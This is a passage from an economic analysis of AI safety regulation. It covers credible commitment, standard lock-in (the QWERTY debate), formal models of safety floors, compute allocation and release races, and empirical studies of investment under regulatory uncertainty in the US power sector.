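The standard remedy for time inconsistency is to limit what the government can do later. Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. With such a delay, a government that wanted to relax the three developers' rule at the deadline would have had to start two years earlier, before it knew who had prepared.

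The same delay would keep an immature standard in force for two years after everyone had seen its faults. But the theory does not require the rule to be a fixed number. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can specify in advance the response to whatever people later observe. A safety law could in principle set out the consequence of each possible test result, but legislators would have to know which tests to name, and for advanced AI they often do not.

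In their study of telephone companies, Levy and Spiller looked for such limits in the form of restraints on the regulator's discretion, restraints on changing the system, and institutions able to enforce both. A statute can impose both kinds of restraint, but in the example it changes nothing by itself, because the government still gains by not enforcing it against three laggards.

**Courts** can supply the third. If the law lets a developer that has invested sue the regulator for inaction, the government cannot ignore the deadline without risking a challenge. This works only where judges are independent and the regulator's duty is clear enough for them to apply. Courts can also weaken a promise, since developers that have not prepared may persuade a judge to suspend the rule.

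An **independent agency** helps if it gives more weight to harm than the government of the day does. An agency that counted harm at twice its normal weight would see a net gain of 3 from enforcement whether it faced one, two or three laggards. Any weight above 1.5 would be enough. Every developer would then invest, and the agency would never have to bar all three. This is a standard argument for appointing someone stricter than the public. The drawback is that if the rule is wrong or events change, the agency will still enforce it when enforcement does more harm than good. Politicians may also replace the agency's leaders or cut its budget, so its independence needs protection.

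**Graduated penalties** remove the need for a stricter official. A fine of 15 does society little harm because the products stay on sale, so the government has no reason to spare three laggards. The fine also exceeds the 10 that the safety system costs, so each developer invests. If the fine were smaller than the cost of compliance, developers would pay it instead of complying. The public also remains exposed until developers comply.

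The government could also bar unprepared developers one at a time, in an order announced in advance. Barring one causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 2, even if the other two are also unprepared, so the threat against the first developer on the list is always believable. That developer invests. The second is then first in line, so it invests too, and then the third does the same. However, courts may object to a regulator that punishes one firm and spares two others that broke the same rule.

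**Public testing capacity** can make exclusion less costly. If government staff could test a late developer's product quickly and readmit it as soon as it passed, the costs in the table might fall by half, to 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Enforcement would then be worthwhile against any number of laggards. The staff could also check a developer's claim that it was not ready. But in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm may investigate less if it expects the regulator to find the harm anyway. Requiring developers to test first and having public staff check their results would reduce this risk.

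These devices address different weaknesses, so adding more of them does not always help. A statute that allowed only a total ban would be hard to repeal, but it would still be hard to believe that the government would impose the ban. An agency that can impose modest fines could be credible even under a law that is easier to amend.

### Promises not to regulate

The same test applies to a promise to leave companies alone. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that firms were holding back investment in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Some politicians wanted to tax the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued correctly that a tax could not affect past investment. But firms deciding whether to drill could see that the same argument would apply to them once their wells were producing.

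An AI company has reason to doubt a government's promise not to impose safety rules. After a serious accident, voters may demand a rule, and imposing one may be the best policy. A new President could also withdraw a promise that rests only on an executive order.

A government could make such a promise more credible by writing it into a statute or even a constitution. Kydland and Prescott observed that a majority might rationally limit its own power to seize wealth, because people save more when they know their savings are safe. The case for binding restraint is weaker when the investment can harm outsiders. In the oil example, breaking the promise reduces future supply, but if a government kept a promise not to regulate AI even after it discovered a serious danger, the public would bear the harm.

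## Theory: how a technical standard becomes hard to replace

The procedures that make a government's promise credible also slow the correction of a bad standard. But even without legal backing, a bad standard can survive if each user would lose by being the first to switch. Economists explained why in the 1980s, and their best-known example was the typewriter keyboard.

### How one keyboard came to dominate

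David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still had a key layout that nothing in their engineering required. Christopher Latham Sholes had worked out most of the layout by 1873, while rearranging keys to stop the arms of his typewriter from jamming. Later designs avoided jams in other ways, and some came with the Ideal layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, so a rival layout could still have become the standard. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

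David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on QWERTY machines. Employers now valued a typewriter more if trained typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that many employers used. This interdependence, which David calls technical interrelatedness, led to economies of scale because each new user made the system cheaper for the rest. The training was also nearly irreversible, because relearning was expensive for typists and employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

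David compares this process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, a red first draw raises the chance of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. Early draws therefore matter more than later ones. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It shows that random events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

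### Five firms and a better standard

Suppose five firms each earn 10 a year under an old standard and would each earn 14 if all adopted a better one. A firm that switches alone earns 4, because its customers, suppliers and auditors still work with the old standard. Each additional firm that switches adds 2.5 to the earnings of every firm on the new standard. A firm that keeps the old standard earns 10 whatever the others do.

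A firm that moved alone would lose 6, so none moves, even though all five know that the new standard is better. Each would earn 4 more a year if they all moved. Three firms that moved together would earn 9 each, less than the 10 they earn by staying, and would go back. Four would earn 11.5 each, and the fifth would join them. A firm that thinks each of the others will move with probability q expects to earn 4 + 10q by moving, so it moves only if q exceeds 0.6.

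The firms might escape by moving one at a time. If four have moved, the last will follow, because it would earn 14 instead of 10. The fourth firm can foresee this, so it will move too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Farrell and Saloner made this argument in a 1985 paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*. They found that identical firms with full information do not get stuck on a worse standard, but that firms unsure of one another's preferences can.

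Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered a switch that has to be gradual, so that early movers bear most of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. In their example, a firm that spent one year alone on the new standard would lose 6, and would need a year and a half with all the others on board to recover it. Each firm would therefore prefer someone else to go first, which leads to what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. They also described the opposite problem, excess momentum, which can arise because a switch strands those who still use the old standard. They found that announcing a product in advance can be critical. A standards body might have a similar influence by announcing a coming revision, because firms that had not yet adopted the old version could wait.

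Now suppose the law gives the old standard a presumption of compliance, as EU law does for harmonised standards. A firm that leaves must prove compliance another way, which costs 3 a year, so a firm that moves alone earns 1. If four of the five firms moved together, they would still earn only 8.5 each, so any one firm can block the switch. If the proof cost more than 4 a year, the firms would be worse off on the better standard even if all of them moved.

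The law can also help firms to switch, depending on which standard it favours:

| Standard with the presumption | Lone mover earns | Firm that stays earns | A firm moves if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, or neither | 4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Old only | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| New only | 4 | 7 | 0.3 |

If officials transfer the presumption of compliance to the new standard, firms that stay with the old one have to pay to prove that they comply. A firm that was sure no others would move would still stay, but even a modest expectation that others would move would be enough to make it switch. How much harder the law makes it to replace a standard therefore depends on how quickly officials can transfer the presumption.

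### What keeps a standard in place

In telecoms, **compatibility between products** is a strong reason to stay with a standard, because a phone is of little use if it cannot connect to the network. Compatibility matters less for AI safety practices. A developer can test its model for dangerous abilities by a new method while its rivals use an old one, and its product will work just as well. Compatibility can still matter, since regulators may want test results that they can compare across companies, and a chip that reports its location needs a server that can read the signal. But if a developer switched to a new safety standard alone, most of its losses would probably come from the law and from auditors.

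The **difficulty of amending the law** makes a method or number hard to replace once a legislature or agency has written it into a rule. Even if everyone agrees that the rule is out of date, somebody has to draft a new one and find time for it on a crowded agenda. US headlamp rules are a well-known case of a requirement that stayed in force after better technology became available. A law that refers to an outside standard is easier to update, but officials and the standards body still have to act.

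Auditors and compliance staff are the nearest equivalent to David's typists. They spend years learning a set of requirements and build checklists and software around it. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens an organisation's communication codes and channels to long-lasting capital equipment. This helps explain why an auditor might keep asking for regular password changes after official guidance has begun to advise against them. In AI safety this effect is still weak because there are few trained auditors, but it will grow as more people learn the first standards. QWERTY took roughly fifteen years to go from about 5,000 machines to dominance, and changing the layout would have been much cheaper at the beginning.

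**Lobbying** by firms that have already paid to comply helped to preserve a good reform in Rodrik's model, but it can also protect a bad standard, especially if compliance is expensive enough to keep new competitors out. Frontier developers are few and large, so they can organise easily. But a developer whose next model would fail the existing test has good reason to lobby for a new one, whether or not the new test is better.

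### The dispute over the keyboard

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout appeared to pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis criticised the Navy's study in *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in Reason. Fourteen typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout increased their speed by 75%, while 18 who took further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.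 Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Liebowitz and Margolis's wider objection, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), applies beyond keyboards. They asked whether markets make errors that somebody could have remedied. An outcome can depend on its starting point without making anyone worse off. People can also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. On this view, persistence is a failure only if a better option was known and worth the cost of switching.

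A one-time switching cost can change which standard firms should choose in the five-firm example. If switching costs each firm 15, the better standard takes almost four years to pay for itself, so firms that expect it to be out of date in two years are right to keep the old one. AI testing methods change fast enough to make this a serious possibility.

Later research gives the lock-in theory some support. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong evidence that particular historical circumstances shaped the development of QWERTY. This shows that history mattered, but the layout may still be a good one. The laboratory evidence favours the theory's critics. *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

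Firms can remain locked in to a standard even when they all know that a new one is better, because each loses by moving alone. A critic could answer that the owner of a better product can profit from organising the switch, by paying people to adopt it early and recovering the money later. This answer is less convincing for a legal standard, because no company can buy the presumption of compliance, and much of the benefit of a better safety test goes to people outside the industry. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

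Legislators can also make the mistake of choosing the best standard available today when they could have waited for better evidence, just as a firm can invest too early in a safety system. The critics' test would not count this as a mistake. The doubts about the keyboard make it a weak example of lock-in, but they do little to settle whether legal standards become hard to replace.

### One standard or several while technology improves

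The EU required a single standard, GSM, for second-generation mobile phones. The United States let operators choose, and at one point four technologies had nearly nationwide coverage there. In *Evolving technologies and standards regulation*, Cabral and Salant (2014) argued that a single standard weakens firms' incentive to improve the technology, because they all share the benefit of any one firm's research.

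An earlier draft, Cabral and Salant (2009), models two firms, each trying to raise its technology by one level. A firm that wants a chance ρ of success must spend ½ρ² on research. Suppose the higher level is worth 0.5 to each firm once both have it. If they share a standard from the start, either firm's success benefits both, and each does best by aiming for a one-in-three chance of success.

If the firms instead keep separate standards until one succeeds, the winner has a stronger position when they negotiate a common standard. Suppose the winner gets 0.6 and the loser 0.4. Each firm then aims for a 40% chance of success, and the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 56% to 64%. Each firm's expected gain after research costs also rises, from about 0.22 to 0.24.

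In the model, firms may therefore put off agreeing on a standard even though a common one would raise their joint profits in the short run. They do so if separate standards cost little in the meantime and the leader earns only slightly more than the laggard. The delay is also best for society if consumers lose little from it, but a mandate may be better if they lose a lot.

EU Commissioner Viviane Reding took the opposite position in 2008, when the EU endorsed the DVB-H standard for mobile television. She said that for the market to take off "there must first be certainty about the technology". This applies the investment claim to a technical standard. Cabral and Salant disputed that a mandated standard is generally best, though they did not judge the DVB-H decision.

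Their result does not transfer easily to AI safety. Phone companies compete on quality that customers notice, whereas an AI developer that could choose among several safety standards might pick the cheapest, since outsiders would bear much of the harm. Cabral and Salant also summarise 1996 research by Jay Pil Choi, which gives a more relevant reason to delay choosing a standard. Trying several technologies reveals which is best, even if no firm gains a competitive advantage from its own. An AI regulator could therefore require developers to run two or three kinds of test on the same models, and wait to choose one until it had compared how well each predicted later problems.

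### Telling a locked-in standard from an old one

Someone who claims that a standard is locked in needs more evidence than its age. They should be able to name a better alternative and give evidence that it tracks the danger more closely. The benefits of switching, including less harm to outsiders, should exceed the cost of retraining, new tools and new law over the period in which the alternative would stay useful. An identifiable obstacle, such as a legal presumption that only the old standard carries, should also be stopping people who know about the alternative from adopting it.

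Company behaviour can help show whether something is preventing a standard from being replaced. If a developer uses newer tests to decide whether to release a model but still submits results from the old ones to the regulator, the law or the auditors are probably keeping the old tests in use. If new companies with nothing invested in the old standard choose it freely, it may persist because it is good enough.

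By this test, GSM was not locked in, even though the EU mandated it. European operators adopted a different technology, WCDMA, for third-generation phones after the EU's telecoms standards institute backed it. The new EN 18286 standard for the AI Act could turn out to be immature, but it would be locked in only if a better standard existed and companies could not switch to it.

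## Formal models of AI developers under safety rules

Usually, one developer trains a general-purpose AI model and other firms adapt it for uses such as medical screening or grammar checking. A government that wants a minimum level of safety must therefore decide which of these companies has to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that imposing a weak rule on the wrong firm can make products less safe, even if nobody doubts that the government will enforce it.

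### Which firm has to meet the floor

In the model, an upstream firm builds the general model and a downstream firm adapts it. They act in a set order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree on the share δ of revenue that the upstream firm will receive.
3. The upstream firm brings the technology to safety level β₀.
4. The downstream firm raises it to β₁ and sells it.

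Either firm can stay out, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise the upstream firm's return (U_G) and the downstream firm's return (U_D) are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r. The parameters c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improvements, which rises with the square of the improvement, so each further step costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Without rules, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The upstream firm stops at 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

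If the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.45, which is less than the market already provides, the upstream firm can respond by investing nothing. The downstream firm then meets the requirement alone, because doing so is still slightly profitable. The upstream firm collects half the revenue at no cost, so it earns 0.225 instead of 0.1875, and safety falls to 0.45. Before the rule, investing nothing would have reduced the upstream firm's profit, because the downstream firm would have added only its usual 0.25 and revenue would have halved.

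The table compares this floor with others, still with equal shares.

| Floor | Upstream firm invests up to | Final safety | Upstream return | Downstream return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 downstream | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 1 downstream | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

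In this example, any downstream floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest floors in that range reduce it most. Laufer and colleagues proved that the model has such a range however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get some. The upstream firm does not always stop investing. In their own example, the floor is 0.49 and the firms bargain over revenue shares after the floor is announced. The upstream firm gets about 88% of the revenue and still invests 0.245, while the downstream firm makes no profit.

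A strict downstream floor raises safety but leaves the downstream firm no profit, because the upstream firm invests just enough to stop its partner from leaving. With floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without rules. They could not reach this outcome by agreement. If the upstream firm invested 0.5 because the downstream firm promised to raise safety to 1, the downstream firm would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. If it stopped there, the upstream firm would earn only 0.125, so the upstream firm would not invest 0.5. Regulation therefore works as a commitment device between the two companies, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some firms openly ask for it.

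Backfiring also occurred when the model included performance as a second quality that firms can invest in. In a simulation of nearly 50,000 games, it occurred when the downstream floor was just below the safety level that the firms would have chosen anyway. The floors that benefited both firms were about equally strict for each. When only the downstream firm had a floor, the upstream firm invested in performance and left safety to the downstream firm. A law that regulates only the uses of AI, on the grounds that the harm occurs there, would encourage this response if its requirements were weak.

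### How much safety the market supplies

Weak rules do no harm in Tsoy's supply-chain model, which has one upstream provider and several downstream firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the downstream firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

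Each downstream firm has a target level of safety, which is higher when accidents are more expensive and lower when training data are more expensive. The firm adds whatever safety is needed to reach that target after the provider's contribution. Firms therefore do less when the provider does more, and total safety stays at the target unless the provider's contribution alone exceeds it.

Competition pushes the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is profit that they lose. But Tsoy found that strong competition can also reduce total safety investment, because it leaves firms with less profit to protect.

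The provider, by contrast, does too little safety training, because its work benefits every downstream firm but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and its general training data lose value when firms apply them to specific tasks, so that quadrupling the data only doubles their effect. While the firms are also investing, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. Final safety doesn't suffer, because the firms fill the gap, but each of them pays separately for work the provider could have done once for everyone. Safety can fall short when the firms do no safety training of their own.

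A regulator can also set a minimum safety level for finished products, which has no effect if it is below the firms' target and raises safety if it is above. A minimum for the provider makes the downstream firms cut their own safety investment, but never by enough to reduce the total. Fines for accidents also raise investment. Strict minimums and fines reduce profits, and the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense.

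The two models seem to disagree because they assume different responses from a downstream firm that receives a less safe AI model. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated downstream firm adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so the upstream firm loses revenue if it cuts back on safety. A downstream safety floor removes that loss. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms make up the whole shortfall even without a rule, so a weak floor changes nothing. Tsoy's assumption is plausible for the errors that the model covers, such as unqualified advice, which a travel agency could train its chatbot to avoid. It is less plausible for a dangerous ability in the general AI model, which a downstream firm may not know how to find or remove.

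### Committing before the safety technology is known

A government may have to choose a rule before anyone knows how safety research will turn out. Gan (2026) estimated the loss from choosing this early in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using a model of one AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator wants to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, which the paper calls a catastrophe, without exceeding a limit on the services that customers lose or delaying new capabilities by more than 12 months.

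Gan takes the starting numbers mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as one scenario's assumptions. In this scenario, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. It gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over those months, safety's share can rise to about 15% throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Using most of the extra safety compute early lowers the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

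The extra computing power could also come from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that will be freed when capability research ends. In the main scenario, taking computing power from customers causes a smaller loss if they can use more than about 64% of the total once that research ends. This result depends heavily on the scenario's assumptions. For example, if capability research starts with more than 64% of the total, taking computing power from research causes the smaller loss, however much customers could use.

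To study early commitment, Gan defined 13 possible versions of the safety technology. They differ in, among other things, how productive safety research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, and whether it also speeds up capability. The regulator must choose fixed shares that respect both limits in all 13 versions. A rule's regret in each version is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than under the best fixed shares the regulator could choose if it knew that version was the true one. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret across the versions is smallest.

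The table shows some results for the 11.5% limit, assuming customers can use all the computing power that research eventually releases. The chosen rule allocates 50% to capability research and 14.5% to safety.

| What turns out to be true | Chance of catastrophe under the rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research works as in the main scenario | 58.1% | 0 |
| It is a quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0 |
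| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.3% | 0 |
| Safety research also speeds up capability | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| It does so and also benefits from growth in total computing power | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the loss from committing early was at most 0.28 percentage points across all the limits tested. In those versions, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and nearly the same shares turn out best. When safety research also speeds up capability, customers lose less from moving computing power into it than the regulator had to allow for. A regulator who had known this could have achieved more safety. Knowing beforehand whether this spillover existed would eliminate the 5.9-point regret, but knowing whether safety research was weak would not reduce it.

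These results support early commitment only for rules that fix how much computing power goes to safety. Such a rule leaves researchers free to change their methods, so we can infer little from its low regret about a law that fixes a particular test. Risk can also be high when regret is low, as the second and third rows show, because regret is measured only against other constant shares. In the main scenario, a planned shift in the shares over the 18 months reduced the chance of catastrophe by almost 7 percentage points, far more than knowledge of the technology did in most versions. A government could write such a schedule into law at the start.

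### Races, pledges and required tests

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release a risky product. Two firms can each release in the first period or wait and test. Releasing reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after paying for part of the harm. The first firm to release keeps more than half the market if the other follows later.

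A simple case shows how this can become a race. Suppose both firms use the same technology, which has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a test would reveal whether it is. The market is worth 1 in each period if the product is safe, and liability is 10 if it is not. Firms that release together share the market and the liability equally, while a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market.

- If both wait and test, each expects 0.45.
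- If one releases early and the other waits, the first expects 0.53 and the second 0.27.
- If both release early, each expects 0.40.

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early. They earn less than if both had waited, and the public bears a 10% risk that a test would have removed. Raising liability to 12 makes waiting the better choice for a firm that expects its rival to wait. A firm that expects its rival to release early will still do the same, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". In this example, liability would have to exceed 12.6 to rule out the race. A rule requiring the test would also rule it out, and would leave both firms better off than if they raced.

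When tests are less reliable, a firm may instead wait for its rival to release and reveal the danger. The firms then release fewer products early than would maximise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues found that the problem changes from racing to excessive waiting as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases early, and competition no longer makes a difference.

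They also calculated that a single firm has the right incentives when its liability equals the total harm divided by the sum of one and the consumer benefit per unit of profit. If the harm is 100 and consumers gain 4 for every 1 the firm earns, liability should be 20. A firm liable for the full 100 would hold back some products worth having, since it receives only a fifth of the total benefit. With two firms, the right liability may still not stop a race, so they see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessment.

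Charging companies for harm also fails if they are more optimistic than the public. A developer that expects harm of 2 will release a product even if society expects harm of 10, because it expects to pay only 2. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) therefore proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first either approves a product or requires a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it either allows full release or orders withdrawal. In the paper's model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

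A law that requires a limited trial before full release commits the government to a procedure but lets it wait for evidence before deciding. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach. Refusing full release after a trial should also be easier than banning a product that everyone already uses, which makes the threat of refusal more believable. However, the trial may reveal nothing. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, so a smaller, safer trial may be less informative.

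Voluntary pledges are an alternative to a rule that binds every developer. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge to act safely. Punishing every developer that took risks sometimes left society worse off, because some risks were worth taking. Punishing only those that broke a pledge produced good outcomes in all the short races the paper considers. This result depends on someone being able to detect a breach and willing to punish it.

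Governments can also raise or lower the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competing developers that divide spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that cares only slightly more often makes matters worse. A promise of cheap computing power could therefore reduce safety even if it removed all uncertainty about supply.

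### What the models assume away

None of these models of government rules includes a regulator that might abandon its rule, which was the central difficulty in the theory of promises that people don't believe. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce rules on that use, and that the company has no aims of its own.

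In the floors example, the upstream firm might have to invest 0.5 before it knows whether the regulator will enforce the downstream floor of 1. It would earn 0.25 if the regulator does, but only 0.125 if not, because the downstream firm would then stop at 0.75. The upstream firm expects to gain from the two floors only if it thinks enforcement is more likely than not. If it doesn't, it would prefer no rules, so doubts about enforcement could lead it to oppose a law it would otherwise support.

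Doubt about enforcement works differently with the weak downstream floor of 0.45. The upstream firm cuts its investment only if it puts the chance of enforcement above 40%, so a rule it considers less likely than that to be enforced does no harm here. The worst outcome occurs when the firm is certain the rule will be enforced and the government then drops it. The upstream firm has invested nothing, the downstream firm adds its usual 0.25, and safety ends at half the level the market would have supplied if no rule had been announced.

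The models also leave out most of the difficulty of measuring safety. Suppose the regulator sets a downstream floor of 0.55, which would raise safety slightly above the market's 0.5, but the official test reads 0.1 too high and both firms know it. The real floor is then 0.45, and the rule reduces safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a firm also cannot raise its test score without raising safety, so the model leaves out compliance spending that achieves nothing. Choi and colleagues allow tests to miss dangers, but they assume firms know how often this happens. In practice, developers of advanced AI often do not know this about their safety tests.

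Even under a rule about computing power, someone must decide what counts as safety research. Gan reports that the AI developer Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power, based on best-effort labels for a single week. A company that could relabel capability work as safety work could meet a 15% requirement without changing its research.

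## Statistical and experimental studies of investment under uncertain rules

Economists have tested the theory that firms delay investment when rules are uncertain mainly in the US power industry. Power companies make large investments that they cannot undo, and regulators record each plant's investments and emissions. A good test also needs similar firms that face the same rule but are less uncertain about it. These are hard to find because legal uncertainty usually affects a whole industry at once.

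### A court challenge in three states

A lawsuit over air pollution provided such a comparison. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. From January 2010, the rule would require coal plants there to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region, argued in court that the rule should not apply to them. In December 2008 the court excluded Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in the programme.

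*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared coal-fired boilers in these three states with boilers in the other states under the rule. A plant can cut its emissions by installing a scrubber, which is expensive to build but cheap to run, or by burning cleaner coal, which it can stop doing at any time. Among boilers that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009. Their emission rates fell by about as much as those of boilers the rule never covered. In 2010, boilers in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to gain a scrubber. The timing fits the court's decision, since a scrubber usually takes one to two years to install.

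An example shows why a plant might choose the cleaner coal. Suppose a scrubber costs 100 and meets any rule for two years. A plant without one spends 30 on coal and permits in the first year. It then buys the scrubber if the strict rule survives in court, and spends another 30 if not. Waiting therefore costs 60 + 70p on average, where p is the chance that the rule survives, so building at once is cheaper only if p exceeds about 0.57. A plant that puts p at 0.9 builds, while one that puts it at 0.5 waits, at an average cost of 95. Waiting ends up costing 130 if the court upholds the rule and 60 if it overturns it, compared with 100 for building at once.

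Dorsey's estimate of the cost of uncertainty has the same two parts. Plants in Florida and Texas spent an extra $333 million on permits, while plants in Minnesota saved $81 million by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need, so the net cost was $252 million. This total depends on how the court ruled, and a plant that lost money by waiting may still have made a sensible choice. A draft Dorsey circulated three months earlier put the cost at $386 million, counting extra permits in all three states. The published article, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reduced the estimate to $124 million and found that plants facing uncertainty cut pollution by 13% less on average.

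The main weakness is that the lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply in the three states, as well as making its future there less certain. A lower chance of the rule applying would discourage scrubbers even if waiting brought no new information, so the 12-point gap does not measure the effect of uncertainty alone. The gap also rests on only 54 boilers in the three states. Those boilers were cleaner to begin with, although the difference in emissions remained when Dorsey matched them with similar boilers elsewhere. Plants in the other states also faced uncertainty, because separate challenges threatened the entire rule, so the comparison captures only the extra uncertainty in the three states.

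The effect also depended on who pays for the investment. Regulators set some plants' prices to cover the cost of what they build, while other plants sell power on the open market and bear the loss if an investment proves unnecessary. The legal challenge raised emission rates about three times as much at the open-market plants, although all of the open-market plants in the three states were in Texas.

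### States that had already reversed a reform

Firms can also doubt a rule because of what the government did before. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 US states passed laws to open their electricity industries to competition, and eight later repealed them. Many states also required utilities to buy a share of their power from renewable sources. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) examined how much renewable capacity firms built after these mandates, treating the earlier repeals as a sign that a state might reverse policy again. Firms invested less in the states that had repealed the electricity reform. Fabrizio said in The Daily Free Press' *BU prof. finds hidden costs in clean resources* that the mandates had no significant impact in those states.

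This tests credibility directly, because the states had adopted the same kind of mandate but differed in whether they had kept earlier laws. The broken promise concerned a different policy, which suggests that reversing policy in one area can weaken a government's commitments in others. However, states that repealed the reform may have differed in other ways that discouraged investors, such as the condition of their electricity markets. There were also so few repeals that the lack of a significant effect is weaker evidence than a precise estimate near zero would be.

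A comparison of Texas and Ontario also suggests that regulatory risk discourages investment. Texas adopted a mandate in 1999 that led to a target of 5,880 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2015, and had far exceeded that target by 2010. Ontario announced in 2003 that it would reach 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and barely got halfway. Holburn (2012) attributes part of the difference to greater regulatory risk in Ontario. Economic, social and environmental factors may also have contributed, as the paper notes, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate their effects from that of regulatory risk.

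Ishii and Yan (2004), in *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied investment in US power generation from 1996 to 2000, when many producers expected states to open their electricity markets but did not know when or how. Companies built less in states and years in which they were less sure that a reform law would pass. In California, investors apparently waited until the reform became law. The state announced its plans in 1994, but nobody applied to build a power plant in 1995 or 1996. Applications jumped in 1997, after the state had enacted the law.

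They had reason to be cautious. In 1998 a subsidiary of Duke Energy began a project in Florida with the support of local regulators, but the state's Supreme Court revoked the project's certificate two years later. Geoffry Roberts, head of another power company, told a Senate hearing in 2001 that his company looked for markets with clear and relatively stable rules, and added that "the rules do not have to be exactly what we want". Roberts was making the investment claim, although he was also lobbying legislators at the time.

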